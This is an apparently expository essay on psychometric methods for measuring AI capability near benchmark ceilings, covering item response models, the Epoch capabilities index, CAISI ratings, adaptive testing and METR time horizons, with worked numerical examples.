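C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter model applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single item. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores rise steeply once models reach that level, and if they range from trivial to very hard, scores rise slowly.

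Ho and colleagues used benchmark averages because many developers don't publish results for individual tasks. This gave them 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, since such models do little to connect the benchmarks to each other.

A computer then fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the scores by minimizing the squared errors plus a small penalty on large values. The penalty has much the same effect as a normal prior centered on zero, so it helps keep the estimates finite.

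The scores alone don't determine the scale. Its zero point is arbitrary, as in the one-parameter model, and so is its unit, because doubling all the slopes while halving all the capabilities and difficulties leaves every prediction unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving one benchmark, an older test of common-sense reasoning called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

On this scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. The harder benchmarks separate the two models much better and provide most of the evidence for the gap.

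The results held up fairly well when Ho and colleagues changed the method. In the main analysis, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Repeating the fit 100 times with some benchmarks randomly removed gave a median of 0.54, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark to fix the scale also made little difference. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. It fit less well where developers seem to have specialized. Claude models, for example, scored higher than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues suggest that later versions could estimate several abilities for each model.

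One of their checks replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about equally well. On the straight line, going from 95% to 99% takes the same increase in capability as going from 50% to 54%, but on the S-curve it takes about ten times as much. Any estimate of how much capability the last few percentage points represent therefore depends largely on the choice of curve rather than on the data.

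### Why new benchmarks look too hard

Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so most scores are on the flat part of the curve near 0%.

Suppose a new benchmark has only two scores: 1% for a model with a capability of 2.0 and 3% for a model with 2.5. The curve through these points puts the benchmark's difficulty at 4.05. If the second model had scored 5%, the difficulty would be 3.39. On a 100-item benchmark, two more correct answers would therefore lower the estimated difficulty by more than a year of progress at the usual rate.

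Estimates of a benchmark's difficulty can be too low by much more than they can be too high. Low scores show that a benchmark is too hard for the models tested, but they reveal little about how much too hard, just as high scores reveal little about how far a model's ability exceeds the test. Some benchmarks also exclude questions that current models can answer, as Humanity's Last Exam did, which makes the first scores misleadingly low.

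This matters most when a new model scores nearly 100% on every benchmark except the new one. If it scores 50% on that one, its capability estimate will be close to that benchmark's difficulty, which in this example could be 3.4 or 4.1. The new model still clearly ranks above the older ones, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The estimate should improve once models score in the middle range on several benchmarks of similar difficulty.

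### The index today

Epoch AI has since changed the method. According to its *Methodology*, the index now uses a Bayesian model with very wide priors on capability and difficulty. Two AI models now fix the scale instead of a benchmark, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores of 0% and 100% don't fit the new formula for random variation, so the program changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%.

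The last step is as arbitrary as Winsteps' similar deduction of 0.3 from a perfect score. In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. So a score of 99.9%, taken alone, corresponds to an index value of 178 on ARC-AGI and 232 on WeirdML. In practice, the model's index value would depend mostly on its other scores, because scores this close to the limit carry little weight.

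The formula lets us calculate how precisely a score measures capability. A small change in capability changes the expected score by αp(1 − p) times as much, where p is the expected score as a fraction. Dividing the usual scatter in scores by αp(1 − p) therefore gives the uncertainty in capability. The table shows this uncertainty for ARC-AGI, assuming a scatter of five percentage points at a score of 50%. In the third column the scatter stays at five points for every score, while in the fourth it shrinks towards the top, as in Epoch AI's formula.

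| Score on ARC-AGI | Implied index value | Uncertainty with constant scatter | Uncertainty with shrinking scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 145.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 152.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 159.4 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 167.3 | 24 | 4.8 |

Assuming that the scatter shrinks is more realistic, since scores near 100% have little room to vary. Even so, a capability estimate from a score of 99% is only about a fifth as precise as one from a score of 50%. This also assumes that the curve approaches 100%. If one task in a hundred has a wrong answer key, a score of 99% puts no upper limit on capability.

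The published index values are less precise at the top too. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.1 a value of 149.6, with a 90% interval from 148.6 to 150.8. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has a value of 162.5 and an interval nearly three times as wide, from 159.3 to 165.8. Saturated benchmarks probably don't explain all of this difference. Models close to GPT-5 have narrow intervals partly because the scale fixes GPT-5 at exactly 150. The original GPT-4, much further from that point at 126.2, has a wider interval than Claude Fable 5.

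### CAISI's ratings

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, fits the one-parameter model to individual tasks. Each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, as in a school exam. In an evaluation published in May 2026, CAISI (2026) used 35 models and 16 benchmarks to rate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, against American ones. It gave equal weight to five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. Here are its results for three of the models:

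| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
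| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rating | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

GPT-5.5 answered every question on OTIS-AIME-2025 correctly, so on that test alone its maximum likelihood ability would be infinite. Its rating is a finite 1260 because it failed tasks on other tests, including 29% of the 285 cybersecurity challenges. The fit matches expected successes to observed ones. At an ability where the model should get 99% of the 30 mathematics problems right, a perfect score exceeds the expected score by only 0.3 of a problem. A few dozen unexpected failures or successes on the harder tests affect the rating far more.

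The ratings of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 differ by 261 points. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a gain of 261 points multiplies them by 10^(261/400), or about 4.5, which is a difference of 1.5 logits. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the 95% interval for this multiplier is about 3.6 to 5.6.

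On most of the benchmarks, the difference in the odds looks smaller than that. GPT-5.5's odds of success on the cybersecurity challenges were 0.71/0.29, or 2.4, and Opus 4.6's were 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, a ratio of only 2.9. This doesn't necessarily contradict the rating. Suppose both models easily solve 40% of a benchmark's tasks and have no chance on another 20%. On each of the remaining tasks, the stronger model succeeds 68% of the time and the weaker one 32%, which gives the stronger model 4.5 times the odds. Their total scores are then 67% and 53%, and the ratio of the odds is 1.8. Mixing tasks of different difficulty hides part of the gap, as mixing pupils did with Thurstone's method, and fitting the results task by task recovers it.

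This can't account for everything. The two models score 81% and 79% on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's audit suggests that faulty tasks limit scores. The one-parameter model has no upper asymptote, so it treats a faulty task as a very hard one.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's rating shows how much the harder tests matter. The model beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but its rating is 199 points lower because it did much worse in cybersecurity, on PortBench and in abstract reasoning. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks. The mathematics results alone would have put DeepSeek ahead of Opus 4.6.

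That ranking might be correct for mathematics, but the tests are too easy to show which of the two models would do better on harder problems, and their ratings don't show it either. All five models that CAISI tested for its July report scored between 95% and 100% on each of the three mathematics tests. GPT-5.5's rating of 1260 therefore mostly reflects its performance in other domains. It indicates how good GPT-5.5 is at difficult mathematics only if ability in mathematics correlates with ability in cybersecurity and programming.

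Small details of the testing procedure also matter more when scores are near the top of a test. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt recommended by Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, and notes that scores were 5–10% lower without it. On a test where all the items are equally hard, a fall from 98% to 93% is a drop of 1.3 logits, or about 227 points on CAISI's scale, which is nearly the distance between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6. The overall rating would change much less, because it also depends on tests of cybersecurity, software engineering and science.

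### How many models a link needs

When a new version replaces an old benchmark, the link between the two often depends on very few systems. Costa (2026) tested two such links in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. For each, Costa fitted a straight line that predicts the new result from the old one, using the systems with results on both versions. A slope of 1 means that the new version shifts every system's result by the same amount, so the distances between systems stay the same.

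The first link connects two versions of METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. Seven systems had results on both versions. The slope of the new horizon against the old, both on logarithmic scales, was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). If one system's horizon was 16 times as long as another's on the old version, it would be about 28 times as long on the new one. The revision appears to have stretched the scale as well as shifted it.

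The second link connects MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Only six systems took both tests. The slope was 0.98 in logits, which looks like a simple shift, but the interval ran from 0.79 to 1.16. In raw percentages, the slope was 1.31. Whether MMLU-Pro spreads models further apart than MMLU therefore depends on the units, and the data don't show which units are right.

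Neither link is dependable. Costa calculates that, with so few systems, the analysis had an 80% chance of detecting a stretch only if it was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% stretch would take about 23 shared systems for the MMLU link and 31 for the METR link, assuming the same scatter and range of scores. Fewer would be needed if they were chosen to cover the whole range. Costa also acknowledges that the method treats the old results as free of error. Errors in those results tend to flatten a fitted line, so the true slopes may be somewhat steeper.

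An error in the slope shifts estimates most for models whose ability is far from the average of the systems used to link the tests. For a model four logits above that average, a 10% error in the slope moves the estimate by 0.4 logits, and a 25% error moves it by 1 logit. A model above the old test's ceiling is far from that average, and it can't help correct the link because its score on the old test is uninformative.

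### The ceiling of the hardest test

The Epoch index and CAISI's ratings fit many benchmarks at once, so they don't depend on a single link between two tests. The Epoch index's formula has no maximum value, as Epoch AI points out, but the tasks in the benchmarks behind it still only get so hard.

Suppose the index used only ARC-AGI and a second benchmark with the same slope and scatter but a difficulty of 165.4, which is 20 points higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are also 20 points apart. A model at 165.4 would score 98.5% on ARC-AGI, which gives an uncertainty of 3.9 points, and 50% on the harder benchmark, which gives an uncertainty of 1.0 point. Nearly all the information about this model would come from the harder benchmark. A model at 185.4 would score 98.5% on the harder benchmark, so the uncertainty would again be 3.9 points, and ARC-AGI would add almost no information.

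The second benchmark has raised the ceiling by 20 points, but it is still the same kind of ceiling. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, they would gain the extra 20 points in about 17 months.

A linked scale can therefore measure ability above the ceilings of its easier tests, but not above the ceiling of its hardest test. Epoch AI partly accounts for this limit. It currently includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for differences in the benchmarks' scales. If a benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope, a model's score on it stops counting towards the four once the model is about 10.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty. At the recent pace, the best models reach that point nine months after they reach 50% on the benchmark. A model that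 had saturated every benchmark would get no index value. In CAISI's one-parameter statistical model, an AI model that solved every task would have an infinite maximum likelihood rating.

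## Adaptive tests and the limit of the question pool

Once a tester has put easy and hard items on one scale, test-takers don't all need to take the same test. An adaptive test selects each item from a large pool based on the test-taker's answers so far, so a weak student and a strong one may see entirely different questions.

### The algorithm

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Start with an estimate of the test-taker's ability, usually the population average.
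2. Give the unused item that provides the most information at that estimate. In the one-parameter model, this is the item whose difficulty is closest to the estimate.
3. Estimate the ability again from all the answers so far.
4. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the test has reached its maximum length. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The early estimates are usually Bayesian, because maximum likelihood gives infinity until the test-taker gets something wrong.

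School tests complicate this a little. *Smarter Balanced CAT Algorithm* (Maeda and Jing, 2024) describes the algorithm that Smarter Balanced, a testing consortium of American states, uses for most of its members. The algorithm picks the first item almost at random, so that students don't all see the same sequence. It balances how informative each item is against the need to cover the syllabus, and it ignores discrimination when choosing items, because otherwise the most discriminating ones would come up too often.

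Suppose B, whose ability is 8 logits, takes an adaptive test with a pool of only seven items, one at each whole-number difficulty from −3 to 3. The test starts with a normal prior that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. B gets everything right:

| Step | Difficulty of the item | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.31 |
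| 3 | 2 | 2.52 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.23 | 1.12 |
| 5 | −1 | 3.24 | 1.11 |

The estimate rises by about 0.7 logits or more at each of the first four steps. By step 5 the test has used all the hard items, and the most informative item left has a difficulty of −1. B's correct answer to it barely changes the estimate, and the last two items would bring it only to 3.25. A stopping rule that required a standard error of 0.3 would never be satisfied.

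The prior also makes the final standard error of 1.11 misleadingly small, since B's true ability is more than four standard errors above the estimate. If the pool had included an item of difficulty 4, step 5 would have raised the estimate to 3.95 and lowered the standard error to 1.07. With enough items up to difficulty 8 and beyond, B would eventually make mistakes, and the test could then measure B properly.

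### Fewer items or a higher ceiling

People often say that adaptive tests solve the ceiling problem. These tests do two things, only one of which depends on the algorithm.

The fifty-item test with difficulties from −2 to 2 had a standard error of 0.40 logits for someone with an ability of 2. This table gives the number of items needed to reach the same precision, assuming that the tester has as many items as necessary at each available difficulty:

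| Items available | Ability of 2 | Ability of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mix of difficulties from −2 to 2 | 50 | 7,900 |
| Adaptive choice from the same difficulties | 25 | 2,500 |
| Adaptive choice, with items of difficulty 8 added | 25 | 25 |

Adaptive choice halves the length of the test for the person at 2. It cuts B's test by two thirds, because the algorithm gives B only items of difficulty 2, but 2,500 items is still far too many. Adding harder items then makes B's test a hundred times shorter. The algorithm allows the pool to include those items without lengthening the test for weaker test-takers, who never have to see them.

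### Borrowing items from higher grades

Schools can take harder items from the tests for older students. MAP Growth, the adaptive test whose scores Hujar used, puts items from several grades into one pool. In *Simulation Study for Evaluating MAP Growth Item Pools with Grade-Level Constraints*, Li and Meyer (2019) of NWEA, which makes the test, examined what it would lose if it stopped pooling items across grades.

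They simulated 500 students at each of many ability levels and gave them tests from three pools. One pool had items from the student's own grade only, another added the grades just above and below, and the third had no grade restriction. The table shows the standard errors for some very able students, in points on the MAP Growth scale, where ten points equal one logit:

| Grade and subject | True score | Own grade only | One grade either side | No restriction |
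|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 reading | 234 | 5.65 | 4.24 | 3.34 |
| Grade 5 reading | 245 | 6.18 | 3.91 | 3.69 |
| Grade 5 mathematics | 247 | 3.62 | 3.09 | 2.98 |
| Grade 7 mathematics | 267 | 3.07 | 2.98 | 2.96 |

The reading test has 40 items and the mathematics test 50, so the lowest possible standard errors are 3.16 and 2.83 points. The unrestricted pool comes close to these minimums in most cases. For the fifth-grade reader, the own-grade pool gives a much larger standard error and also overestimates the student's score by 1.9 points on average, compared with 0.4 for the unrestricted pool.

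In seventh-grade mathematics, adding items from other grades makes hardly any difference at the top, because the seventh-grade pool already contains very difficult items. An item's grade depends on its content, so a test developer can sometimes raise the ceiling by writing harder questions about the same material. The fifth-grade mathematics pool evidently had too few hard questions. When Li and Meyer lifted the restriction, 62% of the items given to the student at 247 came from above fifth grade.

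Even the unrestricted pool has a ceiling. It contains 5,727 items for fifth-grade readers, but the standard error rises from 3.34 points at a score of 232 to 3.46 at 241 and 3.69 at 245, as the hardest items start to run out.

Li and Meyer's simulated students answered exactly as the one-parameter model predicts, so the results show how much a larger pool helps if an eighth-grade item measures the same ability in a fifth grader as in an eighth grader. Benbow and Wolins's comparison of SAT items suggests that this assumption is roughly true of most items but badly wrong for some.

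### Rules on off-grade items

American states must test every pupil each year in certain grades, and federal law long required them to give everyone the same test. It was unclear whether an adaptive test counted as the same test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Educational Assessment and the Elementary and Secondary Education Act*. Education Next complained that federal officials wouldn't let Smarter Balanced use questions from above or below a pupil's grade, so nobody knew how far ahead some pupils were.

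The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 explicitly allowed adaptive tests. A state's adaptive test must measure whether pupils meet the standards for their own grade, but it may also use items from other grades to measure their proficiency and growth (Parent Center Hub, 2023).

The restriction is reasonable because states use these tests to judge whether schools have taught the grade's curriculum, and a fifth grader's answers to mostly seventh-grade questions provide little evidence of that. Off-grade questions might also penalise pupils for not knowing things they haven't been taught. But the restriction can make the tests poor at measuring how able the best pupils are.

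A test can get around this by reporting two scores. In *Influence of Item Pool Characteristics on Repeated Measures for Student Growth* (2014), the accountability score uses 40 to 50 items from the pupil's own grade. A second score, for teachers, also uses up to ten items from other grades, which can be two grades away in reading and one in mathematics.

Smarter Balanced instead holds back off-grade items until the last third of the adaptive test. According to Maeda and Jing, the algorithm then works out how badly an able pupil would have to do on the remaining items to end up below the proficiency cutoff. If the chance that the pupil's true ability is that low is less than one in ten million, items from up to two grades above become available.

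This condition is less strict than it sounds. Two thirds of the way through the test, it requires an estimate at least 1.73 standard errors above the cutoff, which is only about half a unit on the ability scale if the standard error is 0.3. The timing limits exceptional pupils more than the cutoff does, because at most a third of their items can come from higher grades. The algorithm also caps the running estimate at 4, so it never looks for items suited to higher abilities. Maeda and Jing note that off-grade items mainly make up for a shortage of easy questions, so measuring the ablest pupils was probably never the priority.

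MAP Growth has also moved toward grade-level questions. NWEA's *Content Proximity Project and Pilot Study Spring 2022 Research Report* describes a new algorithm that gives them higher priority, to match what pupils have had a chance to learn. The algorithm still selects questions from other grades when a pupil needs easier or harder ones.

### Adaptive tests for AI models

AI researchers have taken up adaptive testing mainly because running a model on every item of a large benchmark is expensive. Some also claim that it helps with saturation.

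Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during pretraining, the long first phase of training. In each test, the algorithm gave a fixed number of items, choosing the most informative item at each step.

With ten items, the adaptive scores predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark with an average error of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for the percentage correct on ten random items. With 500 items the errors were 8.3 and 9.1, so most of the advantage was gone. The adaptive method also selected fewer items known to have wrong answer keys, with an average of 0.01 in a 100-item test of MMLU, compared with 0.75 in a random test.

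The claim about saturation is based on how steadily a model's score rises during training. Hofmann and colleagues tested the model OLMo2-7B on 500 items from HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. In the last 30% of training, its accuracy on random items hardly improved, but its adaptive ability estimate kept rising. Over the whole run, the rank correlation between score and training time was 0.91 for accuracy and 0.99 for the adaptive estimate.

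This is a real improvement, but it comes from hard items that were already in HellaSwag. Averaging their results with those of the easy items had obscured them. With 500 items, the same correlation across all the models and benchmarks was 0.79 for accuracy on random items, 0.85 for ability estimated from random items and 0.88 for the adaptive method. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from accounting for each item's difficulty and discrimination, and the rest from choosing items adaptively. With ten items, nearly all of the gain came from adaptive choice.

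Hofmann and colleagues point out that items none of the 102 models solved all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. A model better than all 102 would quickly reach those items, which the test couldn't rank by difficulty. They recommend regularly refitting the difficulties with results from newer models.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, ran a larger study with more than 3,000 models from a public leaderboard. They start each test with an ability estimate of 0 and choose each item at random from the five most informative. They stop when the standard error falls below a set threshold, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. On HellaSwag, an average of 41 items out of 5,600 gave ability estimates within 0.157 of those from the whole set, on a scale where most models fall between −3 and 3.

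That is impressive for so few questions, but the error is larger than the stopping rule implies. Testing stopped here once the standard error fell to 0.1, which should mean an average error of about 0.08. Part of the gap may arise because Li and colleagues used different estimation methods for the short and full tests.

They also checked the method on newer models. For ARC, a set of science questions, they estimated the item properties from models released before May 2024 and then tested 322 later ones. The average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. The increase is fairly modest, but the later models' abilities may have been within the range of the earlier ones, so the result doesn't show how large the error would be for a model beyond that range.

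Two studies of safety benchmarks, which test for instance whether a model refuses harmful requests, found that adaptive testing similarly reduced the number of items needed. "Ability" here means a tendency to respond as the benchmark rewards. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from 192 models on eight benchmarks. For three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptive items were enough to estimate the full score. This was 97% to 99% fewer items than the full benchmark, and the errors were 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. The researchers caution that the same items may not stay informative for future models.

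Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, report that 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time on the 1,000-item Anthropic Red Team benchmark, yet their ability estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A model that scores 99.9% has still failed one of the 1,000 items, so this only looks like measurement above a ceiling. If the automatic grader had misjudged that response, the model would have had a perfect score, and its estimate would have depended on the prior.

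Adaptive selection can even do worse than random selection when the item properties are poorly estimated. On SafetyBench, for which Spagliardi and colleagues had only 29 models, random selection produced a ranking that correlated at 0.90 with the full ranking after about 556 items. The adaptive method reached only 0.82 after 3,000.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model that gives each AI model one general ability and three more specific ones. From a new AI model's answers to 16 adaptively chosen items, the statistical model predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Taking each item's running cost into account cut the text that the AI models had to process to reach this accuracy from 141,000 tokens (word fragments) to 22,000.

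The tasks were new only to the model being tested. Their difficulty was known because the 55 models used to fit the statistical model had already attempted all of them. Adding items helped less than one might expect, and the error was still above 5 points after 128 items. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too.

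All these studies measure how well a short test reproduces a longer one, and a longer test with a low ceiling is easy to reproduce. Some also lower the ceiling slightly when they prepare the data. Li and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which every model got the same result, including any that every model failed. Removing them was sensible because they had no finite difficulty, but the items that every model failed are the ones needed to measure a stronger model.

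### Generating harder items

People can write only so many hard questions. Computers can generate questions too, most simply from a template, such as an arithmetic problem with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling the blanks differently produces thousands of items of about the same difficulty. These can replace leaked questions, but they don't raise the test's ceiling.

To raise the ceiling, the generator has to change the structure of the problem, for example by adding steps. It can work out the answer as it builds the question, or start from the answer. For instance, it can quickly multiply two large prime numbers and ask the test-taker to find them from their product. The tester can make this problem as hard as they like, and anyone can check the result.

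Items like these may measure something narrower than the original test. Suppose an AI model gets each step of a calculation right 99.9% of the time. It will solve a 10-step problem 99% of the time, but a 1,000-step problem only 37%. The longer problem is much harder, but it mostly measures how reliably the model carries out each step.

A language model can write more varied questions, but their answer keys are less reliable, and selecting the hard questions raises the proportion with wrong keys. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the best available model answers 98% of the other 950 correctly. If it also answers the 50 correctly, it is marked wrong on all of them. A tester who keeps only the questions the model was marked wrong on will have 19 hard ones and 50 faulty ones. Someone has to check the keys independently, by running a program, verifying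 a formal proof or asking experts, and expert checking becomes slow and expensive for the hardest questions.

The tester also needs to know how difficult each new item is. Smarter Balanced estimates this by placing unscored items at random positions in its ordinary tests, regardless of how the student is doing. This works well for typical items. But if students' abilities follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 logit, only about 28 in 1,000 will solve an item of difficulty 4, and about one in 1,800 will solve an item of difficulty 8. If the item has four options, lucky guesses will hide those successes.

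Trying the items on the ablest students is more efficient, and AI developers can do the same with their strongest models. Generated items help here because a tester can make them at every level of difficulty between the old test's ceiling and the strongest model's ability. If some models sometimes pass and sometimes fail at each level, their results link the levels and put the hardest items on the same scale as the old ones. This linking stops at the first level that no model passes. If difficulty has risen by half a logit with each added step so far, the tester can assume that it will keep doing so, but no model's answers can confirm it.

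## Predicting how hard an untried task is

Explanatory item response models predict an item's difficulty from its features. In a simple model, for example, each extra step might make a problem half a logit harder. If the predictions are good, a tester can place a problem on the ability scale before anyone has tried it.

### Difficulty from features

The Austrian psychologist Gerhard Fischer published the best-known version, the linear logistic test model, in 1973. It keeps the one-parameter formula for the probability of success but calculates each item's difficulty, b, from its features:

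b = c + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

Here q₁ is how much of the first feature the item has, w₁ is the number of logits each unit of that feature adds, and c is a constant. Fischer applied the model to calculus problems, using as features the rules a student needed to solve each one.

Suppose students have tried arithmetic problems with one to six steps. The analysis gives c = −2, with each step adding 0.5 logits and fractions adding 1 logit. A three-step problem without fractions then has difficulty −0.5, and a six-step problem with fractions has difficulty 2. A twelve-step problem with fractions, which nobody has tried, should have difficulty 5. If B then solves 95% of such problems, the tester can estimate B's ability at 5 + ln(0.95/0.05), or 7.9 logits, without anyone else's answers.

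Fischer's original model has no error term, so it assigns the same difficulty to any two problems with the same features. Real items with the same features are rarely equally difficult, and later versions of the model add a random error to each item's difficulty.

A tester can validate the model by comparing predicted difficulties with observed ones. This works better on items that weren't used to choose the weights, because a model with enough features will fit almost anything. For measuring above a ceiling, the most relevant check is to leave out the hardest items. In the example, the tester could fit the weights to problems with one to four steps and see how well they predict the difficulty of problems with five or six steps.

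Even this doesn't reach twelve steps, and the usual standard error barely reflects the risk of extrapolating that far. Suppose there are ten problems of each length from one to six steps, with a random error of 0.4 logits per problem. Ignoring fractions, the standard error of a predicted difficulty is about 0.40 in the middle of the range and 0.48 at twelve steps. But if each step after the sixth adds 0.7 logits instead of 0.5, perhaps because people lose track of intermediate results, the twelve-step problem is 1.2 logits harder than predicted.

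Schools already use a scale of this kind for reading. The Lexile Framework predicts how hard a text is from the length of its sentences and how common its words are, and expresses a child's reading ability as the difficulty of text the child can manage. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites it as a forerunner of METR's time horizon, the best-known AI example.

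### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR predicts a task's difficulty from a single feature, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can score the results. METR pays professionals who average about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one programmer takes two hours and another takes eight, the task's length is four hours. When METR has no usable times for a task, it relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian report that it did this for 29% of the tasks.

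The probability that an AI model completes a task of length t is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This resembles the two-parameter model, with ln t as the difficulty and ln h as the ability. The slope β belongs to the AI model instead of the task, so some models' success rates fall more sharply than others' as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon for any other success rate p is:

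h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The 80% horizon is then 12 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 1 hour 11 minutes. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of only 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. AI models usually finish these tasks several times faster, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours. METR's contractors also start with no knowledge of the project, which probably makes them slower than an employee who has worked on it for months, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything an employee does in 12 hours.

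The time a task takes people explains only part of its difficulty. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. METR's formula gives all tasks of the same length the same difficulty, like Fischer's original model.

### The suite reaches its ceiling

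METR has already had to extend its set of tasks once. Version 1.1 increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) nevertheless described the larger set as nearly saturated.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could change an estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

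The fitted curve predicts that Opus 4.6 would complete about 37% of tasks that take people 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Its predicted success rate falls to 20% only at about 120 hours, so the data cover the upper part of the curve but little of the lower part.

The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If a model's true success rate on such tasks is 50%, its measured rate on five of them has a 95% margin of error of about 44 percentage points. Running each task several times doesn't help much if the model tends to pass it every time or fail it every time.

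Mythos Preview is the stronger model, but its upper limit is 55 hours, compared with 66 for Opus 4.6. This suggests that the upper limits are not very informative at this level. METR still thought the suite could distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but since May 2026 its website has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee notes that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR typically wants several attempts. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to take part. The longest tasks therefore tend to have the least reliable times. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that these times are more often guessed than measured.

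The same limit affects a second suite, which measures the time horizons of AI models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated the suite, and could narrow the model's 50% horizon only to between eight minutes and an hour. The horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics tasks.

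### Why failing easy tasks can raise the estimate

Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, written for METR in March 2026, tests how far the horizons depend on METR's own assumptions. In one test, Barry counted Opus 4.6 as succeeding on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

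The reason is that a single curve has to fit both the short tasks and the long ones. Suppose a model completes 70% of four-hour tasks. Here are the curves that pass through that point with two different success rates on one-minute tasks:

| Success on one-minute tasks | Slope β | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.11 | 2.5 hours | 8.6 hours |
| 98% | 0.56 | 1.5 hours | 18.4 hours |

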